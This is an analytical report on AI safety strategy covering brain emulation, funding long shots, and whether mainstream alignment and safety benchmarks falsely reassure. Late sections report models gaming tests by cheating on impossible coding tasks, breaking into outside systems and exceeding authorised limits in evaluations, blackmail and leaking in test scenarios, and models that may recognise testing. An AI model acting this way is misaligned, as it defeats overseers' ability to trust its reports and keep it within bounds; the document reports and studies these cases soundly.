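Critics who accept all these figures can still ask whether a modest investment now is worthwhile as insurance. The assessment estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives would reduce existential risk, the chance of a permanent catastrophe, at a rate of 0.3 basis points (three in 100,000) per billion dollars.

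The calculation has only a few steps. The author gives emulation a 10 per cent chance of providing a safety benefit that is not available more cheaply, and gives governments a 10 per cent chance, if it does, of being able to agree a global moratorium on AI development. Both conditions hold in 1 per cent of cases. In those cases, having emulations before the moratorium collapses is worth a reduction in risk of 1,000 basis points, or ten percentage points. The $100 million would bring emulation forward by about nine days, which raises the chance of arriving in time by about 0.3 per cent. The benefit is therefore

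0.01 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

for $100 million, or 0.3 for a billion.

The moratorium matters so much because the author expects AGI to arrive before emulation. With AGI's help, emulation might take another year, but without a halt, AI would improve during that year and leave the emulations far behind. A permanent moratorium would not make the investment valuable, since the emulations would arrive anyway and getting them nine days sooner would make no difference. The investment gets nearly all its value from a moratorium that lasts about as long as the emulations take to build. If a moratorium were certain instead of a one-in-ten chance, the estimate would rise to 3 basis points per billion. If the usefulness of emulation were certain too, it would be 30. Changing these two guesses raises the estimate a hundredfold. The author used an AI model to help produce the estimates and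 describes the exercise as deliberately very stylised.

The nine days also depend on AI doing most of the remaining neuroscience. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, human researchers would have to do it, and early money might save much more time. The author's formula for the greatest possible gain in the chance of arriving in time is Δ/(eT), where Δ is the time saved, T is the time emulation takes to build, and e is about 2.718. Saving 0.3 months out of 12 gives 0.9 per cent, which the author reduces to 0.3 per cent because a moratorium is unlikely to last the ideal length of time. In an invented case where early money saves one year out of twenty, the maximum would only double, to 1.8 per cent, and the moratorium would have to last around two decades.

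Smaller grants do better in the model. A $10 million grant yields 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, which the author thinks could be worth funding, while a $1 billion grant yields 0.05. The assessment is therefore a stronger argument against a crash programme than against a small research budget.

### The danger of partial success

The calculation treats failure as a waste of money, but another forum essay argues that failure would usually be worse than that. Its author agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful, since it would be a more or less aligned general intelligence that could think fast and improve itself. But some features of the brain are much easier to reproduce than others, so a project would build working models of parts of the brain, and tools for making them, well before it could copy a person. AI developers could then enlarge those parts and train them for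 usefulness, without the features that make people humane. The author thinks that solving nearly the whole problem would be good, but that most projects would solve between 5 and 95 per cent of it, which would be quite bad.

Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make matters worse. It is easier to train a component that works than one that works like a human neuron, so each gap filled this way would make the emulation more capable without making it more human. In the dialogue, Thiergart and Dalrymple had raised a similar concern that a model trained to predict brain activity might behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions.

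There is commercial demand for such parts. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) says that Flourish wants to build brain-inspired models that need far less power than today's. But Flourish also weakens the objection, because a well-funded company may find the same algorithms whether or not safety researchers look for them. The essay replies that this doesn't make helping harmless.

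One defender of emulation proposed working up from flies to mice to small primates, and pointed out that AI companies are already improving their systems without help from neuroscience. The author replied that somebody else could enlarge and train the emulated mouse brain while the project was still working towards a human one. The author also argued that emulation can rescue people from advanced AI only if human brains have some important ability that the AI lacks, and that the project must put that ability into a computer to succeed. But if AI companies have nothing to learn from the brain, it's unclear why a copied brain would help against their systems.

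Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, mostly agrees with the objection to projects that aim to emulate a whole person. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), written in response to Dalrymple's dialogue, he doubted that anyone could copy a brain without understanding how it works. That strengthens the case that such projects do harm, because an understanding of how people learn is what AI developers would most like to have. But he thinks that mapping the wiring of whole brains would do more good than harm. He says the cortex uses a fairly uniform method of learning, which small studies have already examined in detail, while innate drives such as compassion come from thousands of distinct groups of neurons elsewhere. Scientists characterise only about ten of these groups a year. A full map would help them find the groups that make people kind,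 which could be useful for designing an AI's motives. The essay's author still worries that a published map would make partial emulations easier to build.

The expected harm depends on how far the research gets. The 2026 assessment estimates that spending $100 million would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The essay is about projects that come close to success. Its author acknowledges that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and claims no expertise in neuroscience. At current funding, the research seems unlikely to get far enough to do much harm or much good. The objection would be stronger against the billions that a serious attempt would require.

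### Whether anybody in government is reassured

These objections concern timing, cost and side-effects. None of them is that a government relaxed because it expected emulation to work, and the minister who answered the Lords debate on superintelligent AI cited testing and alignment research, not emulation. The 2025 report would give an official little basis for relaxing. It mentions easier alignment as one of several motives, alongside science and medicine, and leaves out social and ethical questions. Schons began with the hope that emulation would reduce risks from AI, but he is now less certain because AI is moving so fast. He mainly recommends emulation as a scientific instrument.

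The safety plan would also be hard to use as an excuse for delay, since on these timelines it is useful only if AI development halts. A related essay proposes preserving the brains of dying people so that they might be revived later, perhaps as uploads, and argues that this would weaken the case for rushing AI in search of cures. Some enthusiasts on the forums may still take private comfort from the prospect of emulation, but they have no evident influence on legislation.

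Brain emulation has taken few people and little money so far. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and the 2026 assessment estimates that funding specifically for emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Some of the larger sums for mapping brains come from neuroscience funders. The United States National Institutes of Health, for example, is paying for a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and it would have reasons to do so even if nobody had proposed emulation as a way to make AI safe.

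## The case for funding long shots

Defenders of moonshots see the small number of people working on brain emulation as a reason to support more of it, though a critic might see it as a sign that the idea deserves little. They argue that a field wastes effort when it crowds into a few approaches, because each extra researcher adds less than the one before, and because approaches that share a weakness can all fail together. They also think funders avoid work that will probably fail, so good long shots stay unfunded even when nobody disputes the odds.

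### Hits-based giving

In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky made the case for funders to back long shots. He was writing on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation he had co-founded, whose causes included risks from advanced AI. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value (probability-weighted average) of 500 deaths prevented, so a funder who wants to do as much good as possible should like them equally. Karnofsky was willing to back work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, and he suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves.

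That arithmetic doesn't favour long shots over safe bets. Karnofsky expected long shots to be better value because other funders avoid them. Governments answer to voters and companies to shareholders, whereas a foundation can spend decades supporting an idea that most people find odd. An idea with strong evidence and wide appeal probably already has funding. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation, whose crop research helped start the Green Revolution in farming, and to Katharine McCormick, who alone paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

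These examples are famous because they worked. Karnofsky acknowledged the problem in a footnote, but answered that his philanthropists would have been on any short list of prominent donors in their fields before they made their gifts. This is only a partial answer, since it leaves open how many failed projects the same donors also paid for.

Neglect can also be a warning sign. Karnofsky noted that a funder who picks exciting projects that no one else supports, with only a superficial understanding of them, will tend to end up with those that others rejected for good reasons. His remedy was to rely on people who know a field deeply, and to side with some of them when they disagree, as they do in alignment. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, attended the workshop where the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI was drafted and admires the people involved, but he does not believe the paper's core claims.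 Under Karnofsky's rule, a funder could still back provable safety.

The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, repeats the example of the two grants in *Hits-Based Giving* but adds a caution. Its staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and they treat this as a practical reason to lean towards safer work even when a riskier option looks better in theory. Their successes include early funding for David Baker, who later shared a Nobel Prize for designing proteins. Their disappointments include a pandemic preparedness campaign after which most of the proposed public funding never came. These examples show that long shots can succeed, but the staff do not give a success rate.

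### A portfolio for an unknown deadline

Ammann's argument depends less on the odds of any one programme. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for an "anytime" portfolio of research. In computing, an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and a better one if it runs for longer. The portfolio likewise has to be useful whenever dangerous AI arrives.

Different safety methods would cover different stages of AI's development. Ammann thinks that testing and training fixes will probably be inadequate for AI that could copy itself out of a laboratory or do its own research. Guaranteed safe AI is meant for those systems, up to the point where an AI could discover new physics by calculation alone. As she understands it, the leading companies mostly expect to have a better idea of how to handle such systems by the time they get there, and some also voluntarily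 promise to pause. If she is right, funding only today's methods would leave a predictable gap in safety methods for those systems.

A portfolio that must be useful at any time needs methods that are useful even when half finished. Provable safety can produce useful partial results, such as verified software for a power grid, but half of a brain emulation would not be useful. Ammann's argument is therefore much stronger for provable safety than for emulation, and strongest for the parts of provable safety that look least like a moonshot.

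In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda vaporware, a term for products that companies announce and never deliver. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the 2024 paper was less than a year old, nobody had promised major projects that year, and ARIA was paying for work that would test the agenda. Both had a point, because a young programme cannot have results yet, but a funder can ask it to name the results that would count as success. Coefficient Giving does this, and turns down projects if its staff are unsure what success would look like.

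### Bednets, vaccines and gene drives

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, has accused effective altruists of neglecting long shots. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and they have long promoted bed nets to prevent malaria. Ngo suggested that they would look back on the nets as a major distraction from vaccines and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a mosquito population. He admitted that he knew little of the details, but he thought that even careful people almost always underrate technological progress, and he worried that the same was happening with AI risk.

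One commenter replied that with malaria, people have usually made the opposite mistake. Around 1970, the commenter wrote, many experts would have predicted that the disease would be gone by now. After smallpox was eradicated in 1979, people expected other human diseases to follow, but none had by 2023. The commenter also pointed out that the vaccine trials took place where nets were already common, so the nets may have helped the vaccines succeed.

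The commenter Linch asked whether the costs left room for a mistake as large as Ngo supposed. Linch estimated that nets for the two billion people at significant risk of malaria would cost about $2 billion a year, or a single payment of $20 billion to $40 billion to supply them forever. According to figures from another commenter, malaria research cost more than $7 billion between 2007 and 2018. Since research has already cost a sizeable fraction of what the nets would, it is unlikely to be hundreds of times better value.

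Ngo estimated that if malaria kills 500,000 people a year and nets prevent a death for about $5,000, getting a vaccine one year sooner is worth up to $2.5 billion. He doubted that this much money could speed up the science by a year, but thought that as little as $25 million might speed up the roll-out by a year. The $2.5 billion figure assumes a vaccine that prevents every death. If the vaccine prevented a fifth of them, the year would be worth $500 million, still 20 times the $25 million.

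He then found an article reporting that the vaccine, called RTS,S, had been in clinical trials since 1997, and that a 2015 decision by the World Health Organization (WHO) had delayed it by almost a decade, including four years spent raising money. This supports his case that effective altruists missed something. It is weaker support for funding long shots in general, because by 2015 the vaccine was nearly finished and was held up by officials and a funding gap. A risk-averse funder could have paid for the last trial.

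Several people also doubted that the nets had diverted anything, because their donors wanted reliable results and might not have paid for laboratory research even without the nets. Open Philanthropy had funded gene drives for years. Ngo praised this but regretted that the wider movement had not made gene drives a central cause.

Events since then have not settled the argument. The WHO credits new tools, including vaccines and improved nets, with helping to avert about a million deaths in 2024, according to TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*, but that total does not separate the vaccines from the nets. The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026) reports that by April 2026, 25 countries were introducing vaccines meant to protect 10 million children a year, while genetically modified mosquitoes were still in development.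 Coefficient Giving says its gene-drive grants have advanced the science but not yet saved lives. Even the vaccines' value for money is in dispute. In a discussion of *Malaria vaccines: how confident are we?*, the president of 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for vaccines, acknowledged bias but argued that most of the nets' apparent advantage disappears when the comparison accounts for vaccines going only to young children.

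The analogy with AI is loose in two respects. A malaria vaccine that arrives ten years late still saves lives, but a method of controlling superintelligent AI may be worthless if it arrives after the AI does. Economists can also estimate what a bed net achieves, while nobody has a comparable estimate for the work of a researcher who tests chatbots.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that mainstream alignment work has a 30 per cent chance of making advanced AI safe, and that 50 more people would raise this to 30.5 per cent. Suppose that the same 50 people could instead run a separate moonshot with a 2 per cent chance of success. The moonshot matters only if mainstream work fails, which happens 70 per cent of the time, so it adds

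0.7 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points

to the chance of safety, against 0.5 for the mainstream option. The moonshot has an advantage of 0.9 points even though it fails 49 times out of 50. The two options are equal when 0.7 times the moonshot's chance comes to 0.5 points, which requires a chance of about 0.7 per cent.

The critics' objection adds another term to the calculation. Suppose a policy, such as a pause on training, would raise the chance of safety by 20 percentage points if governments adopted it, and talk of the moonshot makes adoption 4.5 percentage points less likely. The expected loss is then 4.5 per cent of 20, or 0.9 points, which cancels the moonshot's advantage. The next table shows the result for other odds.

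| Moonshot's chance of success | Points it adds | Advantage over mainstream work | Fall in the chance of the policy that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 point |
| 2% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 points |
| 5% | 3.5 | 3.0 | 15 points |

At odds of 1 per cent, a very small effect on policy is enough to reverse the result. But that effect comes from the publicity rather than the research, and a programme that ministers never noticed would hardly have it. If announcements about mainstream work reassure ministers just as much, the effect cancels out. The effect could also be positive. Ammann argues that formal guarantees would let rivals check each other's compliance without trusting one another, for instance by proving that a data centre had not exceeded an agreed amount of computing. Raising the chance of adoption by one point would be worth another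 0.2 points to the moonshot.

Ngo distrusts this kind of objection. While defending interpretability, which is mainstream work, he compared people who oppose useful research because it might let companies look safe to environmentalists who oppose carbon capture because it might make people feel better. A former climate protest organiser replied that this had never been the prevailing attitude in that movement. Neither estimated how much reassurance there was or how much harm it did.

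Nobody has measured any of the example's inputs. The 30 per cent and the 2 per cent are invented, and real estimates would be opinions. The 0.5 points reflect an assumption of diminishing returns, but defenders of mainstream work who want the field to grow much faster would say that it is nowhere near that stage. If 50 more people would add 1.5 points, the moonshot is the worse choice even before counting any effect on policy. The example also assumes that all 50 could do either job. The closest evidence for the fall of 4.5 points concerns promised remedies for climate change, not AI.

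### When approaches fail together

The factor of 0.7 is correct only if the two programmes succeed or fail independently. In general, the moonshot adds its own 2 per cent chance of success multiplied by the probability that mainstream work fails given that the moonshot succeeds. If the programmes are independent, that probability is 70 per cent.

Mainstream work and the moonshot could easily share a cause of failure, such as a lack of time. Suppose there is an even chance that dangerous AI arrives before either programme can finish. For mainstream work to have a 30 per cent chance overall, it must have a 60 per cent chance when there is enough time. The moonshot's 2 per cent chance overall likewise becomes 4 per cent. Because mainstream work fails in only 40 per cent of the cases where the moonshot could succeed, the moonshot adds 0.8 points instead of 1.4, and a fall of 1.5 points in the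 chance of the policy is enough to cancel its advantage. If the chance of having enough time were 40 per cent, the moonshot would add 0.5 points and have no advantage. A developer that ignores every safety method, or a thief who steals the model, would have a similar effect.

The programmes may also fail for opposite reasons. One researcher on guaranteed safe AI, commenting on Ammann's post, describes safety methods as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and asks how quickly a portfolio can add slices and how uncorrelated the holes are. The researcher also thinks that better language models will help this agenda rather than defeat it. Faster AI progress may make proofs easier to produce but tests less reliable, in which case the moonshot would succeed more often when mainstream work fails. If it succeeded only in those cases, it would add the full 2 points. The insurance argument is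 much weaker for whole brain emulation, which takes a long time and so does worst when AI moves fastest.

Nobody appears to have studied how far the failures of real alignment programmes are correlated, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because each programme succeeds or fails once and the cases that matter most have not happened. A funder can still ask what would make both a moonshot and the programme it backs up fail, and count the moonshot as insurance only against other causes of failure.

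### Odds that nobody can check

Sceptics make the simpler objection that the 2 per cent is a guess. Nobody can tell a plan with a 2 per cent chance of success from one with a 0.2 per cent chance, but in the example the first is a much better bet than mainstream work and the second is a worse one. An enthusiast can make the calculation favour a worthless idea by claiming a modest-sounding 1 per cent chance. Because the method can justify almost any long shot, it doesn't help a funder choose between them.

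Coefficient Giving suspects that it is too optimistic, which makes this worse. If enthusiasts overstate a moonshot's odds threefold, the 2 per cent is really 0.67 per cent, just below the break-even point. Some overstatement is likely even if everybody is honest, because funders hear mostly from people who believe in their own plans, and the plan that looks best is often the one with the most overestimated odds.

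Ngo would answer that confident pessimism has a poor record too. He wrote that great scientists would have ranked flight or nuclear energy among the harder problems a few years before somebody solved it. He also advises pessimists to "play to their outs", which in card games means choosing the move that wins if the one card you need turns up. That is sound advice for choosing among unlikely plans once the likely ones have failed, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the likely ones have failed.

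Both sides of the comparison rest on guesses. The half-point that 50 more mainstream researchers would add is just as hard to check, and if it were really a tenth of a point, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.14 per cent. Sceptics who reject the calculation because its inputs are guesses therefore need another argument for the present allocation.

Karnofsky argued that a hits-based approach differs from arrogance in ways that outsiders can observe, such as whether people state their doubts and study the case against their views. Coefficient Giving asks staff to forecast each grant's chance of success and track how those forecasts turn out. Such a record can show that a funder is habitually too hopeful about grants that succeed or fail within a few years. It is much less useful for checking an estimated 2 per cent chance of controlling superintelligent AI, because hundreds of similar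 bets would have to finish before anyone could distinguish 2 per cent from 1 per cent.

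## The counter-charge that mainstream alignment work reassures falsely

In the worked example, mainstream alignment work had a 30 per cent chance of making advanced AI safe. Some researchers think that figure is far too high. They argue that mainstream work produces a steady flow of results that look like progress, which reassures people who would not be reassured by a long shot. If they are right, most of the false reassurance comes from mainstream work.

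### Searching where the light is

*The Field of AI Alignment* takes Wentworth's comparison with the drunk under the streetlight as given and tries to explain, mainly by selection, how most safety researchers came to work on easy problems. In its example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it knows even when nobody can check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, though it is hard to measure whether his work will help align a superintelligence. As this repeats, people like Alice leave and people like Bob come to make up most of the field.

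Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in the same way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to powerful AI, and also needs a safety strategy, consults two experts. One believes that racing and safety are incompatible, while the other holds a view that can be stretched to allow racing. The company adopts the second view, and the version that spreads among its staff favors racing more than the expert did. Wentworth adds that many newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to approach it, switch to an easier version, and then find a justification for the switch.

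Wentworth admits that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. Neither Bob's results nor the story about him therefore shows whether he is on the right track. Wentworth leaves the argument that Bob is on the wrong track to other essays, so this one explains a pattern without showing that it exists.

### Safety work that built the products

Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities at the three leading companies over the past decade, and that they and their employers justified this as safety work.

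Ngo's account starts with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check. By about 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's alignment team, had each proposed a method. The engineering that followed was mostly training on human feedback, first on toy problems and then on language models. Ngo thinks a far-sighted developer who cared only about capability would have done most of this engineering the same way.

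Scaling had a safety argument too. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted a language model good enough that people could discuss human values with it, and he led the push to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy internally. By 2021 another OpenAI researcher, John Schulman, was working on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who had come to OpenAI because of alignment joined him. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

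Irving moved to DeepMind, where in 2020 he helped start the company's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. The title of the team's paper describes this work as an improvement in alignment. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, later said a real chatbot needed this kind of training. Anthropic's first paper proposed to tackle alignment directly by training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed, so the researchers had to create what they were going to align.

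Ngo does not claim to know that all this was bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He objects that the arguments could justify almost anything. A common one was that if developers neglect one ingredient of progress while others pile up, creating an "overhang", the neglected one may later catch up suddenly, so advancing it now would be safer. Ngo replies that people made this case for algorithms, for investment and for public understanding, each time assuming that something else would keep progress slow. That assumption fails if the same argument is used to speed up every ingredient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster algorithms would reduce an overhang of computer chips. Ngo stopped believing him after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

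Jessica Dai, then a doctoral student in computer science, had made part of this case earlier and from outside the field. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, she argued that the leading alignment methods were almost exactly suited to building better products, and compared them to focus groups. She thought they made chatbots sound good without changing what the underlying models could do.

But a method can help to sell a product and also make it safer. Ngo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which by his account was not trained with human feedback and produced unhinged answers. He takes this as a sign that the training made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell, but it is also a sign that the training improved its alignment. The reassurance is false only if people conclude from a polite chatbot that the same training will control a far more capable system.

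### The defence of human-feedback research

Christiano has defended his work in a retrospective that Ngo quotes. He argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, which would mean that human-feedback research did little to start the boom. He adds that avoiding that research would at best have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. He would rather reach transformative AI when training it costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, since spending would have less room to jump.

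Ngo answers the claim about ChatGPT with a result from OpenAI. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to answers from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. By Ngo's reading, the larger model had learned from good examples. He also notes researcher Beth Barnes's caution that the small model had probably learned to please those particular raters. The result makes it harder to believe that training on human feedback added little, but it doesn't show how much smaller the boom would have been without it.

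The fullest defence comes from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and replied beneath *What just happened?*. He wrote that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place. Researchers studying debate first need human-feedback training as a baseline, because otherwise any success might come from the human ratings rather than the debate. He argued that skipping simple methods almost always backfires. He also agreed with the old argument that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than the alternatives. However, he thought the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect. They assumed that scarce hardware would slow progress later, but many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone.

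Marks also argued that Ngo had counted the downsides of alignment work and left out the benefits. He said that present AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that they reason in text people can read, and that they are useful for tasks nobody can score automatically, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck.

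Another commenter offered some evidence in Christiano's favour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic early writers on AI risk, had praised a follow-up paper on training models to write summaries. Its researchers had predicted that the method would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured where it did. Ngo said this might move him a little towards thinking human-feedback research had been a reasonable bet.

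A separate objection is that the work was useful but companies might have done it anyway, because they have to fix visible failures to sell their products. One participant argued that fixing these failures sooner gains nothing, because the world has the same amount of time to respond once they become obvious. On this view, only research on problems with no commercial urgency adds to safety. The reply was that a company will fix a problem on much weaker evidence than governments would need to agree to a pause. If companies fix problems only as they appear, the extra time from a pause may never come, and the early research still matters.

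### What safety scores measure

Outsiders mostly learn about alignment through test scores, and a score can rise for reasons unrelated to safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how often this happens in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of several dozen language models a capability score by combining its results on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into the single number that best separated the models. For 26 chat models, this number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 tests. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and minus 100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

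| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversing in ways that people like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
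| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the top four safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as the capability benchmarks did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. A company could therefore report progress on safety by training a larger model without making it any safer.

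Their analysis of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, makes the mechanism clear. Suppose one model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and always says it is 60 per cent sure, while another answers 90 per cent correctly and says it is 90 per cent sure. Both know their own limits perfectly. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The weaker model scores

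0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

and the stronger one

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

A developer could present the fall from 0.24 to 0.09 as better calibration when only accuracy had improved. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that isolates calibration.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. A high correlation can be good news, since more capable models will then tend to have less of the problem, and Ren and colleagues themselves advise researchers to move on to problems that scale will not fix. They judge scalable oversight by scores on QuALITY and on GPQA, a science exam, but researchers use those tests to try out methods of supervision, and a model's raw score was never supposed to measure safety. The correlations also compare different models, so they don't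 show whether a training method makes a given model safer. A researcher can test that by keeping the model fixed.

Ren and colleagues reply that such good habits do not last. BBQ, a test of social bias, included questions with clear answers only to check comprehension. Scores on these questions had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues offer little support for moonshots either. They reject alignment theory as a guide to research, whereas Wentworth would recruit people with the skills of a postdoctoral physicist to attack the core problems directly.

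Later studies have found that safety scores also disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models in similar orders. Tests that shared a label for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often ranked models differently, and some pairs gave nearly unrelated or opposite rankings. The paper acknowledges that this may only mean that safety has many dimensions.

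Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model has to pick out unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, because 52.7 per cent of the records were unsafe and the measure gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless one. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

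Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that doesn't finish a harmful task counts as safe whether it refused or failed. Models with more general knowledge tended to do better on retail tasks, but worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information.

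There is also evidence from 2026 that mainstream safety training works. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. But a buyer or a minister can't tell from one good safety score how a model will rank on another test, let alone how it will behave in use.

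### Whether alignment has proved tractable

The counter-charge fails if mainstream work deserves the confidence it inspires, and by early 2026 some researchers had come to think it does. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Researchers once expected powerful AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, without picking up any human values. Language models absorb many of those values from human writing before anyone tries to teach them. Progress has also been gradual, so developers can learn from failures and try again. Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

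According to a 2026 forum essay, writers on AI risk before about 2022 generally assumed that nobody could convey to a computer what they meant by a word such as "happiness". Developers can now describe in plain English how they want a model to behave, and training makes it behave roughly that way. The essay's author thinks the field has not revised its older arguments to reflect this. But he or she calls the problem tractable but unsolved, because users can still trick models into misbehaving and because present systems, with their short memories, are the easiest case.

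Garriga-Alonso's evidence includes an experiment in which training a model against a lie detector cut its lies from 25 to 5 per cent. He also thinks it significant that nobody has seen a model plotting to take over the world, even though people can read models' reasoning. One critic pointed to Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, which describes a test using impossible programming tasks. Testers told the model not to write code that merely passed the tests, and asked it to say if a task was unreasonable. It still cheated in 35 per cent of cases.

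Several people who do mainstream alignment work are less confident in it than its admirers are. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet truly superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, also expect the hard part to come when people can no longer judge what an AI has done. But Greenblatt found that simple methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

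The usual answer to the superhuman problem is to have each generation of AI help make the next one safe. Marks said that for this to work, no generation can succeed in taking over, and each must be able and willing to help align its successor. He thought marginal improvements were valuable under this plan because a slightly more honest model is a slightly better assistant for the next round. Ngo objected that nobody can observe how close a system is to taking over, so developers could believe the plan was working until it failed. Another commenter noted that the automated researchers Anthropic has described would help with fairly simple alignment tasks, which is much less ambitious than Marks's plan.

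One would expect present models to behave well whether the methods will keep working or work only while people can check the results. The optimists have the better explanation of why things have gone well so far, but the pessimists are asking about a situation that nobody has yet been able to test.

### Incidents and a shelved model

Developers' published risk ratings don't settle the matter, because they mostly describe what a model could do, not how likely it is to disobey. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cyber security, it was rating the damage the model might cause. The summer's events are more relevant to obedience, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during evaluations.

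Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A defender of mainstream work can say that the tests worked and that OpenAI gave up a product launch because of them. A critic can reply that the best-funded alignment training in the world had produced a model its own makers didn't trust.

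Both readings are fair, and one such decision cannot show how many faulty models get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's training leaves one model in eight unsafe and its tests catch 80 per cent of those. It shelves 10 per cent of its models, and about 3 per cent of those it releases are unsafe. At a second company, training leaves one model in five unsafe and tests catch only half of those. It also shelves 10 per cent, but about 11 per cent of its released models are unsafe. An outsider could not tell the companies apart by counting shelved models. Somebody would have to measure how often the tests miss a fault, for instance by deliberately training faulty models and checking whether the tests find them.

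Hubinger values "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study misbehaviour, partly because developers can use them to try out and improve methods. They are good for checking whether a test catches known faults, but less informative about faults that nobody has thought of, or about a model capable enough to recognise that it is being tested.

### Which work officials rely on

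Reassurance can mislead only people who rely on it. Companies use tests to decide whether to release models, and the minister in the Lords debate cited testing and alignment research. Nobody has released a model because of a formal proof that it was safe or a promise of emulated brains.

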